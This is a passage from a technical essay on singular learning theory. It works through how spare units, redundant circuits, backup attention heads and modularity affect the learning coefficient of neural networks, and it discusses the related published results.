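The second spare unit adds only 3.5 to the learning coefficient. One can silence the pair by setting the eight incoming weights of the first unit and the eight outgoing weights of the second to zero. One combined change to these 16 weights leaves the network's output the same. In this change, the first unit's incoming weights become a small multiple t of the second unit's, and the second unit's outgoing weights become −t times the first unit's, so the two contributions cancel exactly. The other 15 directions each add one half to the learning coefficient, giving 7.5 for the pair.

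With more spare units, the arrangement with the lowest λ zeroes the incoming weights of half of them and the outgoing weights of the other half. Each pair made of one unit from each half allows such a cancellation. For an even number s of spare units, up to 16, this leaves 8s − s²/4 directions that matter. At s = 16 there are 64, the number of entries in the 8 × 8 block. Adding more units does not raise λ further, because λ cannot exceed half the number of entries in the whole table, 100/2 = 50.

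Spare width in a linear network therefore increases the free energy, but by much less than its parameter count would suggest. With a million data points, widening the network from 2 units to 18 adds 32 × 13.8 = 442 nats. The classical penalty, which counts every parameter, would add 2,210.

The table gives λ for the best solution, and the local value at a trained network can be higher. If the eight spare units in a width-10 network have zero outgoing weights and generic incoming weights, the local learning coefficient is 18 + 64/2 = 50, against a λ of 42. The same width-10 network has λ = 50 if the true map has rank 10, so calculating the penalty for spare width requires knowing how much width the task needs.

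Liu and Suzuki checked the formula numerically on a network with three inputs, three hidden units, four outputs and a true rank of 3. They estimated λ from samples as 6.329, compared with 6 from the formula and 10.5 for half the parameter count.

Extra depth can lower λ. Aoyagi's formula covers linear networks with any number of layers. For the same rank-2 task with every layer ten units wide, it gives λ = 42 for two layers of weights, 39.5 for three and 38 for four, although the number of weights rises from 200 to 400. λ falls because the spare part of the map is a product of matrices, and a longer product has more ways to be close to zero.

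### Spare width with smooth nonlinearities

*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* gives upper bounds on λ for networks of the form y = Aσ(Bx), where σ is a smooth activation function such as tanh or swish. The bounds apply at parameters where the working units have their true weights and all the weights of the spare units are zero.

The simplest case has one input and one output, with tanh units. For small b, tanh(bx) is a sum of odd powers of bx, so s spare units with incoming weights b_i and outgoing weights a_i jointly add

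c₁(Σ a_i b_i)x + c₃(Σ a_i b_i³)x³ + c₅(Σ a_i b_i⁵)x⁵ + …

to the output, where c₁, c₃ and so on are fixed numbers. One could silence the units by setting every a_i to zero, at a cost of s/2. It is cheaper to keep the b_i small, so that the higher powers almost vanish by themselves, and to let the a_i cancel each other in the lower powers.

A rough volume calculation for 100 spare units shows how much cheaper. Let all the b_i have size at most δ, which takes up a volume of about δ¹⁰⁰. To keep the loss below about ε, the coefficient of x^m must be below about √ε. The sum Σ a_i b_i^m is about δ^m times a weighted sum of the a_i, so that weighted sum must be below √ε/δ^m. Choose δ so that this is a real constraint for the ten odd powers 1, 3, …, 19 and for no others. These ten numbers add up to 100. The volume is therefore

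δ¹⁰⁰ · (√ε)¹⁰ / δ¹⁰⁰ = ε⁵,

and the 100 spare units add 5 to λ. They have 200 weights, so half the parameter count would be 100. In general, s spare units of this kind add about √s/2.

The paper's general rule bounds the amount that spare units add to λ. The bound is half the number of power terms that the spare units could add to the output, counting from the lowest power up until the powers sum to the number of spare incoming weights. The last term can count as a fraction, and the count cannot exceed the number of spare outgoing weights. For swish, the available powers are 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on, and the bound for 100 spare units is about 5.2.

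For tanh units with one input, the bound matches an exact result that Aoyagi had already published. With more inputs it can be too high, as in the paper's example of a linear network with d inputs, d hidden units and d outputs whose true map is zero. The bound is d²/2, but for even d the true value is 3d²/8. With d = 8, the bound is 32 and the true value is 24, which is also the amount the eight spare units add to the learning coefficient of the width-10 network above.

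The rule gives upper bounds on λ for a tanh network of the same shape as the linear one, with ten inputs, ten outputs and two working units. At width 2, with no spare units, λ is 20. At widths 3, 4, 10 and 18, the bounds are 25, 30, 60 and 80. Each of the first ten spare units adds 5 to the bound, which is the contribution from setting its ten outgoing weights to zero. After that, the terms that are linear in the inputs run out, and each additional spare unit adds only 5/3. The true values could be lower than these bounds.

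Unlike in the linear network, λ has no obvious ceiling in a tanh network, because each new unit can give the output a shape that the others cannot produce exactly. With one input, λ grows without limit, but only as the square root of the number of spare units. ReLU networks can avoid this increase entirely wherever the spare units can die. Aoyagi's formula for ReLU networks with one hidden layer does not include units that never fire.

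### Three sources of free weights

Nobody knows in advance which units in a trained network are spare, so Bushnaq and colleagues look for free weights by examining what happens inside the network on the training data. They define the effective parameter count as 2λ for the behavioural loss at a chosen loss scale, so a weight that affects the loss quadratically counts as one and a free weight counts as zero. They identify three structures that lower this count and derive the reductions for fully connected networks.

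Linear dependence among a layer's activations frees some of the weights leading to the next layer. If some weighted combination of the neurons' outputs is zero on every training input, any neuron in the next layer can add a multiple of that combination's coefficients to its incoming weights without changing its input on the training data. Each dependence therefore frees one weight per neuron in the next layer. If a layer of 100 neurons feeds another layer of 100, and its activations span only 90 dimensions, then 10 × 100 = 1,000 of the 10,000 weights between them are free, which lowers λ by 500.

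Exact dependence is rare in practice, but approximate dependence is enough at a finite loss scale ε. Bushnaq and colleagues rotate the activations into their principal components and count a component as absent if its typical size is below √ε. With a million data points, this threshold is about 0.001.

Gradients can also be linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of the inputs to a layer has no first-order effect on the network's output for any training example. Each such dependence gives as many directions of zero curvature as there are neurons in the layer before. These directions need not be free, just as w is not free when the loss is w⁴. For example, the loss has no curvature in any of the 20 weights of a spare linear unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. Counting by curvature would give the unit a complexity cost of 0, but its cost is 4, as the 8 × 8 block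 showed. The directions that come from dependent activations are free, because changing the weights along them leaves the next layer's inputs exactly as they were.

A dead ReLU unit has both kinds of dependence. Its activation is always zero, so its outgoing weights are free. Its input has no effect on the output, so the curvature for its incoming weights is zero. The incoming weights are actually free here, since the unit stays inactive when they change slightly.

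The remaining structure consists of synchronised neurons, which are ReLU neurons that fire on exactly the same training inputs and so act together as a linear layer. One can mix the neurons in such a block as long as the outgoing weights undo the mixing, so a block of S neurons gives S² free directions. A neuron synchronised with no other gives one, the rescaling of a ReLU neuron. A layer of 100 unsynchronised neurons therefore gives 100 free directions, while a layer of ten blocks of ten gives 1,000.

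Similarly, if two attention heads in the same transformer layer have identical attention patterns on the training data, their value matrices can be mixed. If each head has dimension d and those matrices have full rank, this adds 2d² free directions. For d = 64, that is 8,192 directions.

The three counts can overlap. If the inputs to a synchronised block span fewer dimensions than the block has neurons, the first count already includes some of the freedom from mixing, so Bushnaq and colleagues replace S with the number of dimensions spanned. They do not claim that the list is complete. A local count can also mislead, for example when a single gate weight silences a circuit. The parameters inside the circuit are free to vary while the gate is exactly zero, but the gate weight itself is not free.

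### How far language models compress

A free weight needs no precision at all, so a network with low λ should be easy to compress. Urdshals and colleagues turn this into a formula for quantisation, which rounds every weight to a point on a grid. Rounding is harmless if the grid cell around the trained weights fits inside the region where the loss rises by at most ε. With d weights and grid spacing s, the cell has a volume of about s^d, and the region has a volume of about ε^λ. Setting the two equal gives

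bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε).

A cell counts as fitting here whenever its volume is small enough, although it can still stick out of a long, thin region.

They tested Pythia models with 14 million or more parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. They used checkpoints from 2,000 to 90,000 training steps and left out later ones because training seemed to have become unstable. For each checkpoint, they found the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. That is a generous allowance, because an increase of 0.5 lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by about 40%.

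The number of grid levels needed rose with the estimated LLC, and straight-line fits over selected ranges of checkpoints had an R² of at least 0.98. Other loss tolerances gave similar curves. A cruder method, which set the grid's range by the largest weight, showed the same trend with worse fits.

The fit is impressive, but it is weaker evidence for the formula than it might seem. In most of these models, the LLC and the number of levels needed both rise steadily during training. Plotting the levels against the training step gives similar curves, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of λ from that of other things that change during training. The formula also predicts that the number of bits, the logarithm of the number of levels, is proportional to λ. A linear relationship between the number of levels and λ matches that prediction only over a limited range.

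The absolute values are far from the compression achieved in practice. Urdshals and colleagues report LLC estimates in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, and they list this among the problems with current methods. For a model with a billion parameters and λ = 500, the formula gives less than a millionth of a bit per weight at their loss tolerance. By contrast, they cite quantised Llama models from Meta that need about half the memory of the originals, and pruning methods that remove about half of a model's weights.

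Part of the gap may come from the loss scale. To keep sampling stable, the estimates use a setting that corresponds to a learner with only 30 data points, so many small effects count as negligible. By the estimator's formula, an estimate of 100 means that the sampled weights had an average loss about 3.3 above the trained model's, while the compression tests allowed an increase of only 0.5. The estimates therefore do not measure what fraction of a model's weights is idle.

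Other kinds of compression gave more mixed results:

- **Factorisation** replaces a weight matrix by a product of smaller ones. Models with a higher LLC generally had to keep more of their parameters, but for the 6.9-billion-parameter model the relationship went flat late in training.
- **Random noise** did more damage at a higher LLC when its size was proportional to each weight. With noise of a fixed size the pattern was less clear, possibly because the weights themselves change in size during training.
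- **Pruning** removed randomly chosen attention heads and then retrained the model for 1,000 steps at a tenth of the original learning rate.

Pruning comes closest to testing for idle parts because it removes whole components. Several of the loss curves from pruning were so uneven that Urdshals and colleagues did not compare them with the LLC.

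## The cost of redundant copies and backups

A redundant circuit does a job that another circuit could also do, unlike a spare unit, which does nothing. How much the second circuit adds to λ depends on how the loss combines the two. Together, they can contribute as much to λ as one copy, as much as two, or an amount in between.

### Sharing a job, standing in, and working separately

When copies add their results, the output depends only on the sum, as in the earlier example, where the output was (w₁ + w₂)x and λ was 1/2. With ten copies whose weights must add up to 1, λ is still 1/2, because the weights can move in nine directions without changing the sum.

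Extra copies leave λ unchanged when the output is linear in their weights, but otherwise they can increase it. Suppose one circuit computes wx + w²x², and two copies, both trained to w = 1, together produce 2x + 2x². Raising one weight by t and lowering the other by t leaves the first term unchanged but adds 2t² to the coefficient of x². The loss in that direction grows like t⁴, which adds 1/4 to λ. Moving both weights the same way adds the usual 1/2, so the pair has λ = 3/4, compared with 1/2 for one copy. In general, c copies of a circuit with d weights, all trained to the same values, have a combined λ of at most d/2 + (c − 1)d/4. Each extra copy adds at most d/4, half the usual d/2, because errors in different copies can cancel to first order, leaving only second-order errors.

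Copies can also act as backups, so that any one of them suffices. The simplest loss with this property is a product K₁K₂…K_c, where K_i is the error of copy i alone. By the product rule, its λ is the smallest λ among the copies. If the copies all have the same λ, the multiplicity rises, by one for each extra copy in the simplest case. Apart from constant terms, four such copies have a free energy about 8 nats lower than one copy after a million data points, which slightly favors having backups.

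Finally, a network may need both copies of a circuit, for example if it uses one to add prices and the other to add dates. If the copies share no weights, the loss is K₁ + K₂ and their full complexities add up. Neither copy is redundant in this network, even though one shared circuit could do both jobs.

### When any k of c circuits suffice

A network may need some of its copies but not all. Suppose that it has c circuits, each with learning coefficient λ₁ on its own, and that it works if any k of them work. Take the excess loss to be the combined error of the k best circuits. To get the loss below ε, some group of k circuits must have errors below about ε. The volume of settings where a particular group does so is proportional to ε^(kλ₁), and the other c − k circuits can do anything. There are finitely many groups, so adding up their volumes changes only the constant. Hence

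λ = kλ₁.

The network pays for k circuits and gets c − k free. If the circuits have different costs, it pays for the k cheapest.

This loss is a special case, because small faults in several circuits can also partly excuse each other. Take three circuits of which any two suffice, with the loss

K = K₁K₂ + K₁K₃ + K₂K₃.

If two circuits are right and the third is badly wrong, K₃ is roughly constant, the loss behaves like K₁ + K₂, and λ = 2λ₁ as before. If all three are right, each circuit can have an error of about √ε, because the product of any two errors is then about ε. The volume is then proportional to (√ε)^(3λ₁), which gives the lower value λ = 1.5λ₁.

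When any k of c circuits suffice, the same argument gives λ = cλ₁/(c − k + 1) at the point where all c circuits are right. This equals kλ₁ when k is 1 or c and is lower in between. For example, if any three of five circuits suffice, λ is 1.67λ₁ instead of 3λ₁. So λ is kλ₁ when the network relies on exactly k circuits, and at most kλ₁ when it has working spares.

### Parallel circuits for modular addition

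The best-known test uses networks that add two numbers modulo a prime p, as on a clock face with p hours. These networks often learn several circuits that each do the addition. Each circuit places the numbers on a circle at its own frequency, combines their positions, and gives every candidate answer a score that is highest near the correct sum. The network adds the scores from all its circuits and picks the candidate with the highest total.

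Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob estimated the LLC of such networks at a hackathon in October 2023. They used single-layer networks of three sizes and averaged five runs for each prime. At p = 53, the largest prime they considered, different runs learned between 4 and 7 circuits, but the LLC estimates were all within about 10% of each other. This contradicts the idea that every circuit has to be right, which would make the LLC of a network with 7 circuits 75% higher than that of one with 4.

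The estimates rose linearly with p, at close to 8p, while the theoretical value for a single circuit was 4p. At p = 53 these are 424 and 212, and 4 to 7 circuits that each added their full complexity would total 848 to 1,484. Panickssery and Vaintrob suggest that their networks' solutions run at least two circuits, which would be the k-of-c rule with k = 2. The factor of 2 is weak evidence for this, because their theoretical value is an effective dimension, which corresponds to 2λ, while the sampling method estimates λ. If they did not convert between the two, the real ratio is 4.

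They also trained networks on random commutative operations, which have no pattern to find, so the network must memorise every answer. Up to p = 25, the estimates followed 0.8p² almost exactly, apart from a constant offset. The training set contained 80% of the p² examples, so the estimates rose by about 1 for each memorised example. At p = 25 the formula gives 500, compared with 200 for a network that has learned to add. For larger tables the memorising networks still had the higher estimates, but the quadratic fit got worse.

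They explain the constant LLC geometrically. The weight settings that run a given circuit correctly form a flat subspace, and a network with several circuits lies where their subspaces cross. For an idealised loss of the product form above, they argue that λ at the crossing equals λ along each piece of the solution set. By the calculation above, the two are equal when any one circuit suffices, but λ is lower at the crossing for k between 1 and c.

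Their result could also arise if the circuits vote and a strict majority must be right. In that case, cλ₁/(c − k + 1) is 2λ₁ for four circuits, 1.67λ₁ for five, 2λ₁ for six and 1.75λ₁ for seven. These values are also roughly constant and close to twice the single-circuit cost. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that trained networks carry out a kind of majority voting among Fourier components, though the voters there need not be whole circuits. Nobody has tested this explanation against the k = 2 one.

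### When independence should fail

Panickssery and Vaintrob note that a network with several circuits has a significantly lower loss than the idealised product predicts, so the extra circuits help reduce the loss. They expect the LLC to be independent of the number of circuits only in a middle range of regularisation, the training penalty that keeps weights small. With strong regularisation, the circuits are small and the LLC should grow in proportion to their number. With very weak regularisation, the circuits are large and the LLC estimate should degenerate.

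A rough model shows why. Suppose each circuit raises the score of the correct answer by 4 relative to each of the 52 wrong ones. With j circuits the loss is log(1 + 52e^(−4j)), which is 0.67 for one circuit, 0.017 for two, 0.0003 for three and 0.000006 for four. A learner with 1,000 data points can ignore losses below about 0.001, so three circuits are enough. With a million data points the threshold falls to about 0.000001, and the learner needs five. In this model k depends on the loss scale and grows with the logarithm of the amount of data.

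If each circuit raised the score by only 1, the first learner would do best with 11 circuits, so a network with 7 would need all of them and their complexity costs would add. If each raised it by 20, one circuit would be enough, and even sizeable changes to its weights would barely affect the loss. This calculation assumes that circuits treat all wrong answers alike, which real circuits do not, but it gives the three regimes that Panickssery and Vaintrob describe.

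Whether the costs of redundant circuits add up also depends on the loss. Under the behavioural loss on the raw scores, they add in full. Scores at different frequencies are uncorrelated when averaged over the inputs and candidate answers, so a change in one circuit cannot cancel the effect of a change in another. The independence result applies to the training loss, which barely changes once the correct answer scores far above the others.

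Evidence from inside these networks also suggests that the circuits are only partly interchangeable. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied networks with p = 59 and kept only some of the circles on which the networks place the numbers. With three circles, one architecture kept 100% accuracy, while the other reached 91.4%, up from 32.8% with one circle. In the less accurate architecture, each circuit works from the midpoint between the two input points, which carries almost no information when the inputs lie on opposite sides of the circle. Different circuits fail on different pairs, so they compensate for each other's errors.

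Zhong and colleagues also found three further circles that pair up with the main three and are well suited to correcting those mistakes, but they contribute little. The main three reach 99.7% accuracy, while the extra three reach 16.7% by themselves.

No replication has counted the circuits. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained 500 networks with the same architecture at p = 53. Of these, 168 grokked, meaning they first memorised the training examples and later learned the general rule. Lakkapragada measured how the LLC changed between the two stages but did not relate this to the number of circuits. On linear networks whose λ is known, the main terms of a fit to the same kind of estimate were about 13% too low, so this error does not help explain a result twice as high as expected.

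Lakkapragada also reports, in a footnote, a regression task with sine waves on which a wide ReLU network that memorised had a lower LLC than a linear model that generalised. The two models had different architectures, so this doesn't contradict the modular addition result, but it does show that memorising need not have the higher λ.

There are other reasons for caution about the original experiment. It was a hackathon project with few runs, and its networks were reportedly less well converged for primes above 50, including the only prime with reported circuit counts. I would take the 10% spread as good evidence that parallel circuits do not each add their full complexity, but it gives little evidence about how many circuits' worth of complexity they add in total.

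### Error correction in Turing machines

In the cases so far, spare copies have at best lowered λ to that of a single copy. Murfet and Troiani (2026), in *Programs as Singularities*, describe a form of redundancy that can lower the λ of a single copy. They study Turing machines, the standard theoretical model of a computer program. A Turing machine moves along a tape of symbols, following a table that gives the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move for each combination of symbol and internal state.

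A table is discrete, so it can't be changed by small amounts. Murfet and Troiani make small changes possible by supposing that the machine sometimes misreads its table. The parameters are the probabilities of each possible misreading, and the machine reads an entry anew at each lookup. The ordinary program is the point where all these probabilities are zero. Near that point, the excess loss lies between two positive multiples of the average, over inputs, of the squared probability of a wrong answer. The excess loss and this average therefore have the same λ.

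The main example is a machine that runs for two steps and accepts any string containing an A. It starts in a "reject" state. One entry switches it to "accept" when it sees an A, and otherwise it moves right. Let w be the probability of misreading that entry as "stay in reject".

- On the input A, the machine stays on the same square after the first step. If it misreads the entry once, it consults the entry again at the second step, so it gives the wrong answer only if it misreads twice, with probability w².
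- On the input BA, it spends the first step moving past the B. It has one chance to see the A and fails with probability w.

When the six inputs A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB are equally likely, the squared probability of error averages w²/6 + w⁴/2. The quadratic term comes from the input BA and makes this parameter's complexity cost 1/2. Without BA, only the w⁴ term would remain, and the complexity cost would be 1/4.

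The general rule follows the same pattern. Say that a machine corrects C errors if any C or fewer misreadings leave its answer unchanged. A wrong answer then takes at least C + 1 misreadings, so its probability contains only products of C + 1 or more parameters. Squaring doubles this, and every term in the loss of order below 2(C + 1) vanishes. If d parameters are all smaller than r, the loss is at most a constant times r^(2(C+1)), and so

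λ ≤ d/(2(C + 1)).

With C = 0 this is the usual d/2, and correcting a single error halves it.

The bound covers only the misreadings that the machine can correct. No machine in this model can correct all of them, because misreading the next state at the last step always spoils the answer. Murfet and Troiani therefore state the bound for a chosen set of allowed errors. Each parameter outside that set can add at most 1/2 to the complexity, by the same argument that limits the complexity added by weights connecting modules.

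### Can extra machinery pay for itself?

Suppose a program has 200 parameters and λ = 100. A longer program runs the same table entries three times and takes a majority vote, a method von Neumann proposed for building reliable computers from unreliable parts. At least two runs must now go wrong to make the answer wrong, so the original 200 parameters contribute at most 50 to λ. If the voting adds 40 unprotected parameters, they contribute at most 20. The longer program therefore has λ ≤ 70, and a Bayesian learner with enough data would assign it higher posterior probability.

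It is an open question whether a real Turing machine can achieve this. The calculation assumes that a misreading in one run cannot affect the vote, but a misread entry can send the machine into any state, including one that belongs to the voting procedure. Murfet and Troiani think that majority voting could help if the voting were free of errors, and they say the main difficulty is errors in the correcting machinery.

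The trick also does not carry over directly to neural networks. Running the same entries again helps the Turing machine because each reading is an independent draw, but a network with a slightly wrong weight makes the same error every time it uses that weight. Separate copies with their own weights can fail independently, but by the k-of-c formula a majority vote among three of them has 1.5 times the complexity of one copy, and this factor rises towards 2 with more copies.

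A network can correct errors with less complexity by ignoring small deviations. Suppose that a circuit of 1,000 weights outputs exactly 1 for "yes" and exactly 0 for "no" on several thousand inputs, and that λ = 500. In a variant of this network, the circuit instead produces a value z that is above 1 for "yes" and below 0 for "no". Two extra ReLU units then compute ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), which is exactly 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Small changes to the 1,000 weights move z but not the output, as long as the two new units keep their trained weights. By Watanabe's bound, λ is at most half the number of parameters that must stay fixed. The two units have six weights and biases in total, so the variant's λ is at most 6/2 = 3.

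The two networks give identical outputs on the training data, but the one with more components has a λ at least 497 lower, even though counting components would rank it as more complex. A checking or clean-up mechanism can free more weights than it uses, so it is risky to argue that training must disfavour a mechanism because it is extra.

### Backup heads in language models

Language models contain something that resembles error correction. The standard example is GPT-2 small completing a sentence about Mary and John in which John gives a drink to someone. Three attention heads, known as name movers, help write "Mary" to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate.

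Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. If every head contributed independently, the ratio would be 1.

Gong and colleagues find backups by measuring how much the effect of removing a head grows once the name movers are gone. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that looked only at the intact model and 50% for chance. The figure fell to 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the backups respond to the loss of these particular heads. They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in the intact model.

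If such a head also stays dormant under small changes to the weights, the free rule applies and the head adds nothing to λ. But real backups may not be dormant. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation on this task to two heads that lower the scores of names the model is about to copy. These heads are active in the intact model, and removing the name movers gives them less to suppress.

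Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that compensation in general comes from components that oppose a signal all the time. They tested four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal from these neurons in steps, from its normal value through neutral to the value for the opposite answer, instead of deleting the neurons.

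As the signal fell, the contributions of most downstream components changed linearly, whereas a backup that switches on would do nothing until the signal had fallen far enough. Of 81 components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those worked against the main neurons. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the response at two others, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that could be tested on the names task also responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights.

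The sample favours components of this kind, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components that write words related to truth or falsehood. Their account still matters for λ, because removing a counterweight changes the intact model's outputs. The counterweight's own weights therefore have to keep their values, like those of any other working part.

In return, a counterweight makes upstream errors less harmful. If it cancels 90% of an error, the resulting loss is a hundredth of what it was. The loss is still quadratic, so λ does not change, but each affected weight can vary over a range ten times as wide, which lowers the free energy by 2.3 nats per weight. For comparison, a quadratic weight adds 6.9 nats at a million data points. λ would fall only if the compensation were exact to first order, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds that it is imperfect and noisy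 and varies between attention heads.

Most of this evidence comes from deleting components, whereas λ depends on the effects of small weight changes, and a backup that takes over after a deletion may not correct a slight error. None of these studies estimates a learning coefficient, and apparently nobody has measured the LLC of a backup head. One could estimate it by varying only the backup heads' weights, first with the name movers in place and then with them removed. A dormant backup should have an LLC estimate near zero in the intact model and a much higher one after the removal, while a counterweight should have about the same estimate in both.

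## Why independent modules may be favoured

Redundant copies can add little complexity because an error in one can compensate for an error in another. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a network can also be less complex when its parts do not interact. The parameters within each module can vary in some ways without changing the loss, and connections between modules can reduce this freedom. Other things equal, a modular network should therefore have a lower λ than an entangled one, and a Bayesian learner should prefer it. This would help people who hope to understand networks by taking them apart.

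### The argument in a small network

Take two modules, each a chain of two weights:

y₁ = a₁b₁x₁ and y₂ = a₂b₂x₂.

Training has set all four weights to 1, and the inputs are uncorrelated, each with an average square of 1. The behavioural loss is (a₁b₁ − 1)² + (a₂b₂ − 1)². Raising a₁ and lowering b₁ so that their product stays at 1 does not change the loss, so the first module has one free direction. The second module also has one, and moving along either direction does not affect the other. The four weights therefore have λ = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

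Now let the second module also read the first module's intermediate value, v = a₁x₁, through a connecting weight w:

y₂ = a₂b₂x₂ + w·v.

If w stays at 1, the loss gains the term (a₁ − 1)². Raising a₁ while lowering b₁ still leaves y₁ unchanged, but it now changes y₂, so this direction is no longer free and λ rises to 3/2. The first module's internal structure is the same as before. The direction stopped being free because another part of the network now depends on a value inside that module.

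Bushnaq and colleagues generalise from cases like this one, arguing that if two networks have equally free modules, the one with fewer connections between modules keeps more of that freedom. They describe the argument as heuristic, and it is consistent with some non-modular networks having a lower λ than some modular ones.

### The constrained loss

To handle connected modules in general, suppose that the second module reads several internal variables v₁, …, v_m of the first, and that the connecting weights keep their trained values. A direction inside the first module is certain to stay free only if it leaves the first module's outputs and all of these variables unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore define a constrained loss for the first module:

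L₁,C = L₁ + average over inputs of the squared changes in v₁, …, v_m.

The constrained loss L₁,C has a λ at least as high as that of L₁. With the connecting weights still fixed, the λ of the whole network is the λ of L₁,C plus the λ of the second module's own loss. In the small network, L₁,C is (a₁b₁ − 1)² + (a₁ − 1)², which has λ = 1, and the second module adds 1/2. If each module reads from the other, the second module also needs a constrained loss.

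A single variable can impose many constraints, because its value on each training input has to be preserved. If v is a weighted sum of ten independent inputs, a module that uses v can fix ten weights that were free before.

The sum is only an upper bound, though Bushnaq and colleagues state it as an equality. It can be too high because the second module may be able to undo a change in v. Suppose the second module multiplies v by a weight a₂, so that y₂ = a₂a₁x₁. Raising a₁ and lowering b₁ and a₂ by the same factor leaves both outputs unchanged. The true λ is 1, but the sum is 3/2. The comparison rule shows that the sum is never too low as long as the second module responds smoothly to v.

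### How connection strengths add up

Connections vary in strength, and a very weak one should hardly count. If the second module reads v through a weight w, changing v by δ raises the loss by about w²δ². At loss scale ε, v can move by about √ε/w before the change matters. If w is below √ε, v can move across its whole natural range, assumed to be about 1, and the connection has no effect at that scale.

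The table gives the cost when v depends on one otherwise free direction and ε = 0.000001, which corresponds to about a million data points.

| Connecting weight w | Tolerated change in v | Cost in nats | Share of full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 6.9 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 2/3 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 1/3 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A connection of strength w costs log(w/√ε), and the costs of separate connections add. If √ε = 0.001, two connections of strength 0.01 cost 2.3 nats each, so together they cost as much as one connection of strength 0.1. If the strengths added instead, the pair would cost as much as one connection of strength 0.02.

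Bushnaq and colleagues express this as a change in the effective parameter count. In their rule, a connection of strength w removes a share 1 − 2(log w)/(log ε) of the degrees of freedom that a full-strength connection would remove. But they define λ(ε) as a slope, and under that definition any connection well above √ε counts in full, because the tolerated range of v shrinks in proportion to √ε regardless of w. The graded shares describe the total volume that the connection removes, which is what matters for free energy, so the rule is still useful.

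The rule leads to a method for finding modules, which treats the network as a graph of interacting variables and divides it to minimise the sum of log(strength/√ε) over the connections between groups. This can give a different division from minimising the sum of strengths. At ε = 0.000001, ten connections of strength 0.01 contribute 23 nats and one connection of strength 1 contributes only 6.9, so the method would cut the strong connection rather than the weak ones. The weak connections have a total strength of only 0.1, so minimising the sum of strengths would cut them instead. At ε = 0.0001, the weak connections fall to the threshold and contribute nothing, so the two methods agree. The modules found can therefore depend on the chosen loss scale.

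The rule assumes that every connection would remove the same number of degrees of freedom at full strength and that the constraints are independent. Bushnaq and colleagues think the constraints are rarely fully independent, and they offer the rule as a starting guess.

### Letting the connecting weights move

So far the connecting weights have kept their trained values. In the small network, letting them move removes the modular advantage completely. With w free to vary, the behavioural loss is

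(a₁b₁ − 1)² + (a₂b₂ − 1)² + (wa₁ − w*)²,

where w* is the trained value of w. If the modules are connected, with w* = 1, a rise in a₁ can be offset by lowering both b₁ and w, so the free direction survives. There are five weights and three constraints, and λ = 3/2. If the modules are separate, with w* = 0, the connecting weight has to stay at zero, which costs 1/2. Again λ = 3/2.

Much of the freedom in a real fully connected layer also survives a new connection. A ReLU neuron can be rescaled, or a block of synchronised neurons mixed, because the outgoing weights, including the connecting weights, can undo the change. The freedom that comes from linearly dependent activations does not change any neuron's value, so it does not matter which neurons receive those activations. Of the three sources of free weights that Bushnaq and colleagues list, a new connection can break only the dependence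 among gradients, because it can make the output depend on a variable that nothing used before.

The argument is stronger when a module's internal values can vary in ways that a few connecting weights cannot undo. For example, the clean-up circuit described earlier turns a rough value z into an exact 0 or 1, which lowers λ from 500 to at most 3. If a second module reads the cleaned-up answer, the connecting weight adds at most 1/2 to λ. If it reads z itself, z has to keep its exact value on several thousand inputs, and λ can go back up to nearly 500. In this example, a narrow interface that carries the cleaned-up result preserves almost all of the saving.

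Bushnaq and colleagues say they cannot confidently conclude that networks with more separate modules have lower λ overall, because their argument leaves out changes in the connecting weights.

### Other ways the argument can fail

The argument assumes the networks are otherwise equal, but modular networks may fit the data less well. With a million data points, a loss 0.001 higher adds 1,000 nats to the free energy, about as much as increasing λ by 72. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may not have modular solutions with low loss.

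They also say that modularity could raise the effective parameter count for some other reason, although they know of no compelling one. One plausible reason seems to be that fully separate modules cannot share circuits. Suppose two tasks both need an intermediate result that takes 200 quadratic weights to compute. Two fully separate modules each need their own copy, and the two copies together add 200 to λ. One shared circuit adds 100, plus the contribution of the weights that read from it, and saves up to about 1,380 nats at a million data points. One could still call the shared circuit a third module with its own interface, so sharing counts against complete separation but is compatible with modules that communicate through a few variables.

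Another possibility is that non-modular solutions are far more numerous than modular ones. With enough data, the number of solutions matters less than λ. Having a million equally good solutions instead of one lowers the combined free energy by only 13.8 nats, however much data there is. A difference of 1 in λ changes the free energy by the same amount at a million data points, and by more as the data grows. But a large network may have many more than a million non-modular solutions.

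Trained networks are somewhat modular, but this does not show that they become modular because of λ. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a study by Filan and others, which found that the weights of vision networks were more modular than those of comparable random networks. They also cite work on biological networks that attributes modularity to a direct penalty on connections, or to environments that change in modular ways. A penalty on connections would make networks modular regardless of how modularity affects λ.

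### Removing free weights from the picture

Free weights make networks harder to reverse-engineer because their values can be meaningless. Bushnaq and colleagues conjecture that a representation without this freedom would need only as many parameters as the effective parameter count, which is 2λ for the behavioural loss. They also show that one can use free directions to remove connections, which should make the network easier to interpret.

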